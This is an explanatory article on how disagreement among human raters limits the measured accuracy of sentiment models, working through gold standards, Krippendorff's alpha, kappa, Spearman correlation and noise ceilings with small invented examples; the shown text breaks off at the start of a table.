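# How disagreement between human raters limits the measured accuracy of sentiment models

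## How sentiment models are scored against human labels

Sentiment analysis uses software to estimate how positive or negative a text is. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define sentiment as the positive or negative orientation a writer expresses toward an object, such as a restaurant, a film or a political candidate. Companies run sentiment models on product reviews and social media posts. Literary scholars run them on novels to get a rough emotional outline of the story from how sentiment rises and falls between sentences.

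Researchers check a sentiment model's output against people's judgments of the same texts, because no instrument can measure sentiment directly. These people, called raters (many papers say annotators or coders), often disagree with one another. The meaning of a model's score therefore depends on the raters' task and on how the researchers combined their answers.

### Labels and valence scores

The simplest way to collect judgments is to have raters choose between positive and negative, usually with neutral in between. This works well for a lot of text. Almost any reader would label "awful pizza and ridiculously overpriced", one of Jurafsky and Martin's examples, as negative.

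Even careful raters are unsure how to label some sentences, and Mohammad (2016) lists several kinds in *A Practical Guide to Sentiment Annotation*. "Yay! France beat Germany 3–1" is good or bad news depending on the reader's team. "The war has created millions of refugees" describes a terrible event in a flat tone, so a rater who labels the event will choose negative and a rater who labels the tone will choose neutral. Mohammad recommends a more exact question ("What kind of language is the speaker using?"), separate options for mockery and mixed language, and a note telling raters to pick the answer most people would agree with, even if their own reading differs. That note probably makes the labels more consistent, but it also makes each label partly a guess about other readers.

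Categories also lump together texts that differ in strength. In *DimABSA*, a dataset of customer reviews and financial reports in six languages, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) note that "good" and "excellent" are both labeled positive. They used valence instead, a number for how negative or positive a text is, from 1 (extremely negative) through 5 (neutral) to 9 (extremely positive). Categories also cause a problem for literary scholars who plot sentiment across a novel. *Continuous sentiment scores for literary and multilingual contexts* (Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues, 2025) explains that these scholars have to smooth the sequence of sentence scores, and if the scores cluster at three values, smoothing flattens the curve toward neutral.

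People are not very good at rating sentiment with numbers. Mohammad notes in the survey *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) that two raters may score the same item differently, and that even one rater struggles to stay consistent over a long list. Lee and colleagues tried to help their raters with a picture scale, a row of drawn figures whose faces run from a frown to a smile. In another method, best-worst scaling, raters don't give numbers. They see four items at a time and pick the most positive and the least positive, and researchers calculate a score for each item from many such choices.

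### From several ratings to one gold standard

Because any one person's reading of a text may be unusual, researchers usually collect several ratings for each text and combine them into a single reference value. Together, these values form the gold standard, and a model's score measures how closely its outputs match them.

To get one label per text, researchers commonly average the raters' valence scores. For categories, they take a majority vote or use adjudication, in which another person decides the texts that split the raters. *SemEval-2026 Task 3* (Yu, Becker and colleagues, 2026), a competition for sentiment systems, used all three methods. It averaged five raters' valence scores, took a majority vote of five raters to confirm the topics of political and environmental texts, and had a third person decide when two raters marked different words in a review as the opinion or its object.

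The rule for combining ratings matters mainly when raters disagree. Suppose three people rate the sentence "Well, that went brilliantly" on the 1–9 scale. Two hear sarcasm and give it a 2, and the third takes it at face value and gives it an 8. The mean is 4, which is close to neutral, though none of the three read the sentence that way. A majority vote makes the sentence negative and discards the sincere reading. An adjudicator will label it negative or positive, depending on that person's own reading. Whichever rule the researchers use, the gold standard holds one value for this sentence, and that value doesn't show that the raters disagreed.

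Some rules for combining ratings deliberately remove disagreement. Lee and colleagues collected five valence ratings for each item, dropped any rating more than 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, and averaged the rest. If four raters give 2, 2, 3 and 3 and the fifth gives 8, the rule drops the 8 and the gold value falls from 3.6 to 2.5. This makes sense if the 8 was a mistake, but less sense if the fifth rater noticed something the others missed.

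Literary datasets tend to have fewer raters. *Distilling Literary Sentiment from LLM Annotations into an Ordinal BERT Model* (2026) presents a sentiment model for fiction and tests it on 1,923 sentences from Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea* that two people rated. With two raters, a majority vote cannot resolve a disagreement, and a one-point change by either rater moves the mean by half a point.

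### Accuracy, F1, mean absolute error and Pearson correlation

The table uses five invented sentences to show how the usual measures work. It turns numbers into labels using the cut-offs that Lyngbaek and colleagues applied to literary sentences: 3 and below is negative, 7 and above is positive, and anything between is neutral.

| Sentence | Three raters | Gold (mean) | Gold (majority label) | Model's score | Model's label |
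|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The soup was cold and the waiter was rude. | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | negative | 1 | negative |
| The train leaves at nine. | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | neutral | 5 | neutral |
| Well, that went brilliantly. | 2, 2, 8 | 4 | negative | 7 | positive |
| The lamp in her window was out again. | 4, 2, 3 | 3 | negative | 5 | neutral |
| I love this place. | 9, 8, 7 | 8 | positive | 9 | positive |

**Accuracy** is the share of texts for which the model's label equals the gold label. Here that is three out of five, or 0.60.

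**F1** combines precision and recall for one category at a time. For the negative category, precision is the share of the texts the model labels negative that are negative in the gold standard (one out of one), and recall is the share of the gold negatives that the model labels negative (one out of three). F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.50 for the negative category; the average over all three categories is 0.61. F1 is useful because most sentences in many datasets are neutral, so a model that always outputs "neutral" can get high accuracy even though its F1 for negative texts is zero.

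**Mean absolute error** is the average distance between the model's score and the gold score. The distances in the table are 1, 0, 3, 2 and 1, so the error is 1.4 points.

**Pearson correlation** is the covariance of the two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1 and reaches 1 when the model's scores, plotted against the gold scores, fall exactly on a rising straight line. Here it is 0.85. Spearman correlation, common in work on literature, is the same calculation applied to the scores' ranks.

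A model that scored every text exactly one point higher than the human label would have a perfect Pearson correlation of 1 but a mean absolute error of 1 point. Buechel and Hahn report both measures in *EmoBank* (2017), a large collection of sentences with emotion ratings.

All of these numbers depend on the raters as well as on the model. If the rater who took "Well, that went brilliantly" at face value had caught the sarcasm and rated the sentence 2, its gold mean would drop from 4 to 2. The model's mean absolute error would then rise from 1.4 to 1.8 and its Pearson correlation would fall from 0.85 to 0.66, even though its outputs had not changed. If an adjudicator had instead ruled the sentence sincere, the model's accuracy would rise from 0.60 to 0.80. One rating has an outsized effect in a set of five sentences. In a set of thousands, the effects of isolated rating errors mostly cancel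 out, but those of a steady level of disagreement across the whole set do not.

### Reliability and validity

A gold standard can be unreliable, meaning that other raters would have given other labels, or it can lack validity, meaning that the labels fail to capture the sentiment of the text. *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings*, a post on the Unofficial Google Data Science blog, explains the difference with a bathroom scale. A scale that shows a different weight each time the same person steps on it is unreliable, while one that always reads five pounds too high is reliable but not valid. Averaging many weighings corrects for the random variation but doesn't remove the five-pound error.

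Researchers can estimate the reliability of human labels from inter-rater agreement, which is how closely different raters' labels for the same texts match. They sometimes also use self-agreement, which is how closely one rater's labels match when that person labels the same texts twice. For literary sentiment, they usually report Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, or Spearman correlation.

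Validity is harder to measure because there is no record of a sentence's true sentiment to compare labels with. If five raters all miss the irony in a sentence, they can agree perfectly on the wrong label. For some sentences, it is doubtful that a true value exists. *Evaluating language models*, a university course page from Applied Language Technology, describes gold standards as abstractions that people impose on language, which is ambiguous enough for other people to divide it up differently.

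Raters disagree more about literature. Lyngbaek and colleagues observe that literary prose tends to evoke feeling through concrete objects and situations, with few openly emotional words. A lamp in a window may seem desolate to a rater who has read the previous chapter and neutral to one who sees only that sentence. Neither is mistaken, because one rated the sentence in context and the other rated it alone. The researcher has to decide which rating the gold standard should record.

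The reliability of a measuring instrument limits its validity, so labels that change whenever the rater changes cannot closely track sentiment. This well-established point resembles the popular claim that noisy labels limit how well any model can do. But the instrument here is the raters, not the model, so the claim about models does not follow without a further argument.

### The claim that human agreement is the upper limit

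Many people claim that a model cannot score above the level at which humans agree with each other. *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (Boguslav and Cohen, 2017) describes the intuition that if people can't agree on a classification more than some percentage of the time, we shouldn't expect a computer to do any better. Prominent researchers have repeated the claim for years. A team whose model reaches the agreement figure may therefore conclude that the task is solved and the dataset is no longer useful. If the claim is false, the team has stopped too early.

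"Ceiling" and "upper bound" can mean at least three things. In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) suspect that some of the confusion comes from writers using the same word for different claims, though they have the impression that most writers mean a strict limit.

**A strict mathematical bound.** Take two raters, A and B, a model M, and any measure of agreement. The claim, in the form Richie and colleagues give it, is that

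agreement(A, B) ≥ ½ × [agreement(M, A) + agreement(M, B)]

for every model. In the table above, if we compare the three raters' labels two raters at a time, they match in 11 of 15 comparisons, or 0.73. On the strict reading, then, no model could match the individual raters more than 73% of the time on average. One genuine counterexample is enough to sink a claim like this. But it does have to be genuine. The inequality sets the model against individual raters, while published scores mostly set it against a gold standard built from several, and papers often give the model's result as F1 and the raters' agreement in a chance-corrected coefficient. A model with an F1 of 0.80 on data where the raters' coefficient is 0.70 has not yet broken the inequality, because the two figures measure different things.

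In one of the statements that Boguslav and Cohen collected, Resnik and Lin call human agreement the "upper limit on our ability to measure automated performance". A model might judge sentiment better than any of the raters, but its score would not show it, because a gold standard with errors in it counts some correct outputs as wrong. If an inattentive adjudicator marks the sarcastic "Well, that went brilliantly" as sincere praise, a model that correctly outputs "negative" loses a point. Any gold standard that contains random error sets some limit of this kind, but the argument doesn't show that this limit equals the agreement between two raters. An average of five ratings, for instance, should contain less random error than any one of them.

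The weakest version of the claim that rater agreement limits model accuracy is that models tend to score low on datasets where raters agree little. Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović lean toward this version in *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016), where their main hypothesis is that agreement "approximates an upper bound" on a classifier's performance. A large collection of datasets in which agreement and model scores were unrelated would refute it, but a single model that beats the raters would not. There is reason to expect the tendency, since sentences that confuse people are often hard for models too, and inconsistent labels are poor training material. But a tendency across datasets does not set a limit within any one of them. If raters agree at 0.6 on a set of poems, a scholar can reasonably expect a modest score from a model, but cannot conclude that 0.6 is the best score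 any model could reach.

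## Calculating Krippendorff's alpha and Spearman correlation from sentiment ratings

Researchers use several formulas to measure agreement between raters, and the same ratings can give 0.4 under one and 1.0 under another. Krippendorff's alpha compares the distance between ratings of the same text with the distance between ratings picked at random from the whole dataset. Spearman correlation depends only on how similarly two raters rank the texts from most negative to most positive.

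### The alpha formula, worked through on five sentences

Klaus Krippendorff developed alpha for content analysis, a research method in which trained readers sort texts into categories by written rules. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, put it forward as that field's standard measure of reliability. The formula is

α = 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ

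Dₒ, the observed disagreement, is the average difference between two ratings of the same text. Dₑ, the expected disagreement, is the average difference between any two ratings in the dataset, regardless of text. If the raters agree perfectly, Dₒ is 0 and alpha is 1. Alpha is 0 if two ratings of the same text differ, on average, as much as two ratings picked at random, and negative if they differ more.

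Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, breaks the calculation into steps, beginning with a table of ratings. Here are the five invented sentences from earlier, with each rater's score and the resulting label.

| Sentence | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The soup was cold and the waiter was rude. | 1 (negative) | 2 (negative) | 3 (negative) |
| The train leaves at nine. | 5 (neutral) | 5 (neutral) | 5 (neutral) |
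| Well, that went brilliantly. | 2 (negative) | 2 (negative) | 8 (positive) |
| The lamp in her window was out again. | 4 (neutral) | 2 (negative) | 3 (negative) |
| I love this place. | 9 (positive) | 8 (positive) | 7 (positive) |

The next step is the coincidence matrix, a count of how often each label appears alongside each other label on the same sentence. Every pair of ratings goes in twice, once in each order, and the researcher divides each sentence's pairs by the number of its ratings minus one. The three negative labels for the soup make six ordered pairs, which, divided by two, add 3 to the negative–negative cell. "Well, that went brilliantly" adds 1 to negative–negative, 1 to negative–positive and 1 to positive–negative. The full matrix for the labels is:

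| | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 5 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Neutral | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Positive | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 7 | 4 | 4 | 15 |

The division makes each rating count exactly once, so each total is the number of times the raters used that label. Diagonal cells hold matches and the rest hold mismatches. Four of the 15 units are mismatches, so Dₒ is 4 ÷ 15, or 0.267.

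Dₑ is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the 15, without replacement, differ. That chance is 2 × (7×4 + 7×4 + 4×4) ÷ (15 × 14), or 0.686. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.267 ÷ 0.686 = 0.61. Alpha is lower than the share of matching pairs, 0.73, because it corrects for matches expected by chance.

### Nominal, ordinal and interval differences

So far, every mismatch has counted the same, so a neutral–negative split is as bad as a positive–negative one. Alpha lets the researcher change this by weighting each pair of values c and k with a difference function, δ²(c, k):

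Dₒ = (1 ÷ n) × Σ o(c, k) × δ²(c, k)

Dₑ = (1 ÷ n(n − 1)) × Σ n(c) × n(k) × δ²(c, k)

Here o(c, k) is a cell of the coincidence matrix, n(c) is the total for value c, n is the number of ratings, and the sums run over all ordered pairs of values. The nominal function, used above, is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch.

The interval function is the squared difference, (c − k)². It suits valence scores if the step from 2 to 3 means as much as the step from 6 to 7. Averaging the scores into a gold standard relies on the same assumption, so interval alpha is a natural choice for averaged valence ratings. For the five sentences, Dₒ is 6.00, Dₑ is 13.37 and alpha is 0.55. Squaring weights large gaps heavily. The ratings of 2, 2 and 8 for the sarcastic sentence account for 80% of the observed disagreement, and if the third rater had caught the sarcasm and rated the sentence 2, alpha would be 0.90.

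The ordinal function is for values that have an order but no fixed distance between them. To get the distance between two values, Krippendorff counts the ratings that lie between them, adds half the ratings at each of those two values, and squares the total. The raters in the example used negative 7 times, neutral 4 times and positive 4 times. Before squaring, negative and neutral are 3.5 + 2 = 5.5 ratings apart, and negative and positive are 3.5 + 4 + 2 = 9.5 apart. Ordinal alpha for the labels is 0.54, lower than the nominal 0.61, because one of the two disputed sentences has both negative and positive labels.

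In real data, alpha is usually higher with the ordinal or interval function than with the nominal one, because raters confuse neighboring values more often than distant ones. Krippendorff's demonstration dataset gives 0.743 with the nominal function, 0.815 with the ordinal and 0.849 with the interval. The gap is much larger in ratings published by Hayes and Krippendorff, which Gwet (2015) reanalyzed in *On Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient*. Five people judged the tone of 40 newspaper articles about a political challenger, from "sure loser" to "likely winner", and alpha was 0.48 with the nominal function and 0.76 with the interval function. Someone who reads only the 0.48 will think the raters could barely agree, when most of their disagreements were between adjacent categories.

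A reported alpha is therefore hard to interpret without its difference function, and even "ordinal" can refer to different functions. Krippendorff's ordinal distance depends on how often the raters used each value. Gwet replaces it with a simpler set of weights, and the R package *krippendorffsalpha* (Hughes, 2021) places neighboring ranks at equal distances. Hughes also found that replacing the squared difference with the absolute difference, which a researcher might do to reduce the effect of outliers, lowered alpha from 0.84 to 0.61 on 323 pairs of hip-cartilage measurements.

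### Missing ratings and the bootstrap interval

Crowdsourced sentiment datasets rarely have every rater label every text. Alpha can still be calculated, with any number of raters, because each sentence's pairs of ratings are divided by one less than its number of ratings in the coincidence matrix. A sentence with four ratings has 12 ordered pairs, divided by three, and one with two ratings has 2 pairs, divided by one. Sentences with a single rating are excluded because there is no other rating to compare it with. In Krippendorff's demonstration, four raters left 7 of 48 cells blank and one more rating had no partner, so the calculation used 40 ratings.

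Krippendorff's alpha can be calculated when some ratings are missing, but the missing ratings can bias it. If raters skip the sentences they find hard, easy sentences make up too much of the data and alpha comes out too high.

An alpha calculated from 100 sentences is also only an estimate, because another 100 sentences from the same novels would give a different value. Many statistics have a textbook formula for how much an estimate is likely to vary. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) explains that, in Krippendorff's view, alpha has no such formula because its distribution is unknown. The usual solution is the bootstrap. A computer draws 100 sentences from the original 100 with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and then recalculates alpha. It does this a thousand times or more, and the middle 95% of the results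 form a 95% confidence interval. The computer draws each sentence with all its ratings because alpha depends on comparing ratings of the same sentence. *K-Alpha Calculator* (Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori, 2024) presents a free web page that does this.

Bootstrap intervals for alpha can be very wide. Hughes bootstrapped Krippendorff's twelve-item demonstration and got an alpha of 0.74, with an interval from 0.46 to 1.00. Much of the uncertainty came from one item that the four raters had each rated differently, and without it alpha was 0.86. Hughes also found that a bootstrap procedure Krippendorff had recommended makes intervals far too narrow, with 95% intervals that covered the true value only 74% of the time. Hughes's own version recalculates Dₒ for each resample and keeps Dₑ fixed.

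Gwet argues that resampling is unnecessary and gives a direct formula for the variance, valid for a reasonably large number of texts. Hughes's simulations found that the formula works well when the distribution of the estimates is roughly symmetric. Gwet also separates how much alpha would change with other texts from how much it would change with other raters as well, which an ordinary bootstrap over texts does not do. For the newspaper articles, the nominal alpha of 0.48 has an interval of 0.34 to 0.61 if only the articles are treated as a sample, and 0.24 to 0.72 if the raters are too. The wider interval is the relevant one for a gold standard, which is supposed to represent more than the opinions of the five raters.

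### Spearman correlation between raters

Spearman correlation compares two raters at a time by computing the Pearson correlation between the ranks of their scores. The most negative sentence gets rank 1, so rater 1's scores of 1, 5, 2, 4 and 9 become ranks 1, 4, 2, 3 and 5. Tied scores each get the average of the ranks they occupy. Rater 2 gave three sentences a score of 2, and these occupy ranks 1, 2 and 3, so each gets rank 2.

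The Spearman correlation is 0.89 for raters 1 and 2, 0.31 for raters 1 and 3, and 0.34 for raters 2 and 3. Researchers usually report the mean, here 0.52, but the separate figures are more informative because they show that rater 3 differs from the other two. Alpha can't show this because it pools all the raters.

The mean correlation is also unreliable if pairs of raters share few texts. *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) reports a mean Spearman correlation of 0.646 across 60 pairs of reviewers who scored several AI systems, with individual pairs ranging from 0.20 to 1.00. Most pairs had only four items in common. With four items and no ties, the correlation changes in steps of 0.2, so swapping two adjacent items in one reviewer's ranking lowers it from 1.0 to 0.8.

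Unlike alpha, Spearman correlation also requires knowing which rater gave which score. Suppose someone sorted the ratings for each of the five sentences from lowest to highest before saving them, so that "I love this place" reads 7, 8, 9. Alpha stays at 0.55, but the average Spearman correlation between the columns rises from 0.52 to 0.77 because the columns now hold the lowest, middle and highest scores instead of each rater's scores. If a published dataset contains only the number of raters who chose each value for each sentence, it is still possible to calculate alpha, but not Spearman correlation.

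### Raters who agree on the order but not on the scores

Suppose rater A gives five sentences the scores 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and rater B gives them 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The raters never give the same sentence the same score, but both rank the sentences 1 to 5 in the same order of positivity, so the Spearman correlation is 1.00.

The ratings of each sentence differ by two points, so the observed disagreement, Dₒ, for interval alpha is 2² = 4. The expected disagreement, Dₑ, calculated from all ten scores, is 6.67. Alpha is therefore 1 − 4 ÷ 6.67 = 0.40.

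Spearman correlation falls only when raters disagree about order. B could stretch the scale as well as shift it, and the correlation would still be 1.00. For this reason, *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures for language research, advises against treating correlations as reliability in the strict sense. Alpha counts any difference in scores as disagreement, whether it comes from a rater's consistent habit or a one-off mistake.

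The intraclass correlation, a family of measures from psychology and medicine, makes the choice between these two approaches explicit. It starts from the idea that a rating is a true score plus an error. Hallgren (2012), in *Computing Inter-Rater Reliability for Observational Data*, defines reliability as

reliability = variance of true scores ÷ (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

The versions of the intraclass correlation differ in what they count as error. The absolute-agreement version includes steady differences between raters, unlike the consistency version. The one-way version is for designs where different people rate different texts, so it counts all differences between raters as error. Hughes shows that interval alpha is this one-way correlation under the standard statistical model. It therefore also estimates single-rater reliability, the share of the variance in one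 rater's scores that comes from real differences between texts.

For raters A and B, the measures come out as follows.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 1.00 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 1.00 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.56 |
| Intraclass correlation, one-way | 0.43 |
| Interval alpha | 0.40 |

The small gap between the last two values is due to having only five sentences, and it vanishes in large samples.

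Whether the two-point gap matters depends on how the researcher builds the gold standard and scores the model. If both raters score every sentence, the means are 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. These keep the order both raters gave, so the gap doesn't affect a model scored by correlation. If the raters split the work, the gap can distort the order. For example, if B scores the third sentence and A scores the fifth, both sentences get a 7, although each rater would put the fifth two points higher. In this situation, the low alpha reflects the reliability of the gold standard better than the Spearman correlation does.

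In the biomarker study, the consistency version of the intraclass correlation averaged 0.888, rated "excellent", while alpha was much lower. *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* attributes the gap to some reviewers scoring consistently higher than others. That is probably part of the reason, but the 0.888 is also the reliability of the reviewers' average score, whereas alpha describes the reliability of a single reviewer, which is normally lower.

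### High raw agreement and low alpha

Skewed labels are a common source of confusion about alpha. Suppose two raters label 100 sentences from a novel. They both choose neutral for 90 sentences and positive for 2, and on the other 8 one chooses neutral and the other positive. Their raw agreement is high, at 92%.

Of the 200 labels, 188 are neutral and 12 are positive. Dₒ is 0.08. Dₑ, the probability that two labels drawn at random differ, is 2 × 188 × 12 ÷ (200 × 199) = 0.113, which is low because most draws give two neutrals. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.08 ÷ 0.113 = 0.29. If the same raters had agreed on 46 neutral and 46 positive sentences and split on 8, raw agreement would still be 92%, but Dₑ would be 0.503 and alpha would be 0.84.

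Artstein and Poesio explain that when one label is rare, a coefficient such as this 0.29 is close to the chance that one rater uses the rare label when the other does. If each rater was the only one to choose positive on four of the eight split sentences, then each labeled six sentences positive, and the other rater agreed on two of those six, a rate of 0.33. This is also the F1 score for the positive category when one rater's labels are scored against the other's.

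The estimate is also unstable because it is based on so few sentences. In a bootstrap, about 13% of the resamples would contain neither of the two sentences that both raters called positive. Alpha is below zero in those resamples, so the 95% interval also extends below zero.

Cohen's kappa, the older and better-known measure for two raters, falls in the same way. It is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

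and takes chance agreement from each rater's own label frequencies. Alpha pools the raters' labels. If each rater chose positive alone on four of the split sentences, kappa is 0.29. If the same rater did so on all eight, kappa rises to 0.31, because the formula expects less agreement from raters with such different habits. James describes nominal alpha for two raters as equivalent to Cohen's kappa, but this example shows that the two aren't quite the same. Nominal alpha is nearly identical to another coefficient, Scott's pi, which also pools the labels. Artstein and Poesio recommend pooled coefficients for judging whether an annotation procedure would give the same results with other raters, while noting that the difference is usually small.

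The original version of kappa also covers only two raters and doesn't count near misses as partial agreement, though a weighted version does. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) recommends kappa only for two fixed raters using unordered categories, and the general form of alpha when ratings are missing.

### The dispute over chance correction

Critics call the low coefficient on skewed labels a paradox. Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described it for kappa in 1990, and Gwet extends their objection to any coefficient that calculates chance agreement in the same way. Gwet objects that this method treats every rating as a guess, when at most a few are. Gwet's alternative, AC1, uses a chance term that shrinks as labels become more lopsided. With two categories and a share p of positive labels, that term equals 2p(1 − p). For the 100 sentences, p is 0.06, chance agreement is 0.113 and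 AC1 is 0.91.

Defenders of the coefficient say it should be low when the items being rated are nearly all alike. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) presents Gwet's objection and a reply from Helena Kraemer and colleagues, who argue that high reliability is hard for any measure to achieve in that case. Artstein and Poesio argue that reliability means being able to tell the categories apart. If 95% of items belong to one category, two people who label at random in those proportions will agree on about 90.5% of them.

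Suppose instead that the raters never agreed on a positive sentence, with both calling 92 sentences neutral and splitting on the other 8. Raw agreement is still 92%, but alpha falls from 0.29 to −0.04, while AC1 stays at 0.91. So AC1 doesn't distinguish raters who sometimes recognize the same positive sentence from raters who never do. This is a serious weakness for a sentiment dataset, because a model's main task is to find the few sentences that aren't neutral. The older coefficient S assumes that chance spreads labels evenly over the categories, so it can rise if the researcher adds categories that nobody uses, a point Artstein and Poesio trace back to William Scott's work in 1955. On these 100 sentences, adding an unused "negative" option raises S from 0.84 to 0.88.

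Still, the critics are right that a low alpha is easy to misread. An alpha of 0.29 doesn't mean that 71% of the labels are wrong, and here a model that reproduced one rater's labels would score 92% accuracy against the other's. Raw agreement and alpha measure different things, and several recent studies report both. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports percentage agreement with alpha and kappa to separate inconsistent judging from the effects of imbalanced labels. *Exposía* (2026), a study of academic writing and its assessment, found slightly negative alphas on two criteria where nearly every submission got the default rating and raters departed from it on different submissions. It uses raw agreement as the main measure and alpha to flag problems.

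Dropping alpha altogether goes too far. *Automatic Bone Removal in CBCT Scans of the Body Trunk*, a medical imaging study in which almost all ratings were 1 and a handful were 2, reports only percentage agreement because alpha and the intraclass correlation are unstable in such data. But percentage agreement can't show whether the readers would identify the same images as bad. With so few bad images, no coefficient could show this, and the only fix is to collect more of them.

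### Why the same raters look less reliable on mostly neutral text

Valence scores have the same problem, even though they have no categories. In the table below, two raters score five varied sentences and then five mostly neutral ones. In both sets, B's scores differ from A's by +1, −1, 0, +1 and −1, in that order.

| Texts | Rater A | Rater B | Spearman correlation | Interval alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
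| Varied | 2, 3, 5, 7, 8 | 3, 2, 5, 8, 7 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Mostly neutral | 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 | 5, 4, 5, 6, 5 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

A one-point slip is small compared with the distance between an angry sentence and a happy one in the varied set, but in the neutral set it is as large as any real difference between the sentences, which is enough to change their order. Dₒ is 0.8 in both sets, but Dₑ falls from 11.6 in the varied set to 0.9 in the neutral set, which lowers alpha.

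This follows from Hallgren's formula for reliability, because the variance of the true scores has shrunk while the variance of the errors hasn't changed. Hallgren illustrates this with two imagined studies in which the same people rate therapists' empathy from 1 to 5. At a community clinic, the ratings cover the whole scale and reliability is good. At a university clinic that trains its therapists in empathy, nearly everyone gets a 4 or 5, and reliability is low. Peer review of grant proposals has the same problem. *Enhancing Psychometric Analysis with Interactive SIA Modules* (2024) describes a demonstration in which the reliability estimate is often zero when it is based only on proposals within a restricted range of quality, even though reliability may be adequate over the full range.

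If a rater gives every sentence a 5, Spearman correlation is undefined because that rater's scores have no variance. If every rater does so, they agree perfectly, but alpha is also undefined because the observed disagreement Dₒ and the expected disagreement Dₑ are both zero.

Hallgren suggests widening the scale, for instance from five points to nine, if researchers expect the ratings to bunch up. This helps when raters notice differences too small to record on the original scale, but not when the sentences really are all neutral. Another option is an index that leaves out the differences between texts. *An ordinal measure of interrater absolute agreement* (2019) describes one called r_WG, which compares the spread of ratings within each text with the spread that evenly scattered ratings would have. It gives 0.94 for both sets in the table. This fairly describes how close the two raters'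 scores are, but it doesn't show that in the neutral set the scores give almost no information about which sentence is more positive.

So alpha may be lower on a novel than on product reviews simply because the novel has more neutral sentences, even if its raters were just as careful and its sentences just as easy to read. The same problem arises when researchers split one dataset by label and calculate alpha inside each part. *RedactionBench* (2026), a benchmark for redacting text, calculated alpha separately for passages that raters nearly always redacted and passages they nearly always left alone. Alpha fell sharply in both groups despite high raw agreement, because there was hardly any expected disagreement within each group to compare with the observed disagreement. To find out whether raters have more trouble with neutral sentences than with emotional ones, it is better to compare the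 average gap between their scores, in points, for each kind of sentence.

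## The highest correlation a perfect model can reach with averaged ratings

Single-rater reliability, which interval alpha estimates, is enough to calculate how well a perfect model would score. If two raters' valence scores have an alpha of 0.40, a model that always output the true valence would have a correlation of 0.63 with either rater and 0.88 with the average of five such raters. The calculation rests on Charles Spearman's 1904 idea that an observed score consists of a true score and an error. *Charles Spearman* (Revelle, 2014) traces classical test theory, the traditional statistical theory of psychological tests, to this idea.

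### True valence plus error

In this account, each rating has three parts:

rating = μ + T + E

Here μ is the average valence of all the texts, T is how far one text's true valence is above or below that average, and E is the rater's error on that text. The errors average zero and are independent of T and of each other.

*Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* (ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark) defines the true score as the expected score over all possible raters. A sentence's true valence is therefore the average rating it would get from an unlimited number of readers, not a property independent of them.

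Because T and E are independent, their variances add up to the variance of the ratings. If we scale the ratings to have variance 1, the variance of T is r, the single-rater reliability, and the variance of E is 1 − r.

We can now show why interval alpha estimates r. Two ratings of the same text share μ and T and differ only in their errors, so their average squared difference, the observed disagreement Dₒ, is 2(1 − r). Two ratings of different texts also differ in T, so their average squared difference is 2. This is the expected disagreement Dₑ, apart from a few pairs that come from the same text. Alpha is therefore 1 − 2(1 − r) ÷ 2, which equals r. Hughes's link to the one-way intraclass correlation assumes normally distributed ratings, but this argument requires only the variances.

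### From one rater to the average of several

Two raters' scores for the same texts share only T, so their covariance is r. Both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 1, so their Pearson correlation is also r.

A perfect model outputs μ + T, without error. Its covariance with one rater is also r, but its standard deviation is √r, which gives

correlation of a perfect model with one rater = r ÷ √r = √r

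This is higher than r because only one of the two sets of scores contains error. When r is 0.4, it is 0.63.

Averaging k raters leaves T unchanged and divides the error variance by k. The reliability of the mean is the share of its variance that comes from T:

R_k = r ÷ (r + (1 − r) ÷ k) = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

The Spearman–Brown formula, which Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910, gives the reliability of the mean of several raters' scores. For five raters with an average pairwise correlation of 0.4, the reliability of the mean is (5 × 0.4) ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.4), or 0.77.

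The covariance between a perfect model and this mean is still r, and the mean's standard deviation is √(r ÷ R_k). The correlation is therefore

measurement ceiling = √R_k

For the five raters, that is √0.77, or 0.88. Many papers call this figure the noise ceiling.

The human baseline replaces the perfect model with one of the raters and uses the average of the other k − 1 as the gold standard. The rater's standard deviation is 1, not √r, so the result is

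human baseline = √(r × R_(k−1))

With five raters and an r of 0.4, each rater correlates with the average of the other four at 0.54.

*SCRIBE* (2026), a study that uses language models to score the meanings of words, has data with almost exactly these values. In it, 921 people rated how strongly a concept has a given property, on a scale from 0 to 6. When they saw the concept without a sentence around it, single-rater reliability was 0.40, and one person's ratings correlated with the average of four others' at 0.54, as the formula predicts. Reliability fell to 0.27 when the concept appeared in a sentence written to weaken the property, and to 0.24 when the sentence was written to strengthen it. At these reliabilities, the formula predicts correlations of 0.40 and 0.37, and the actual correlations were 0.39 and 0.37.

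### Ceilings and baselines for one to ten raters

The table gives the perfect model's correlation with the average of k raters, and below it the human baseline for the same k raters.

| r | Comparison | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
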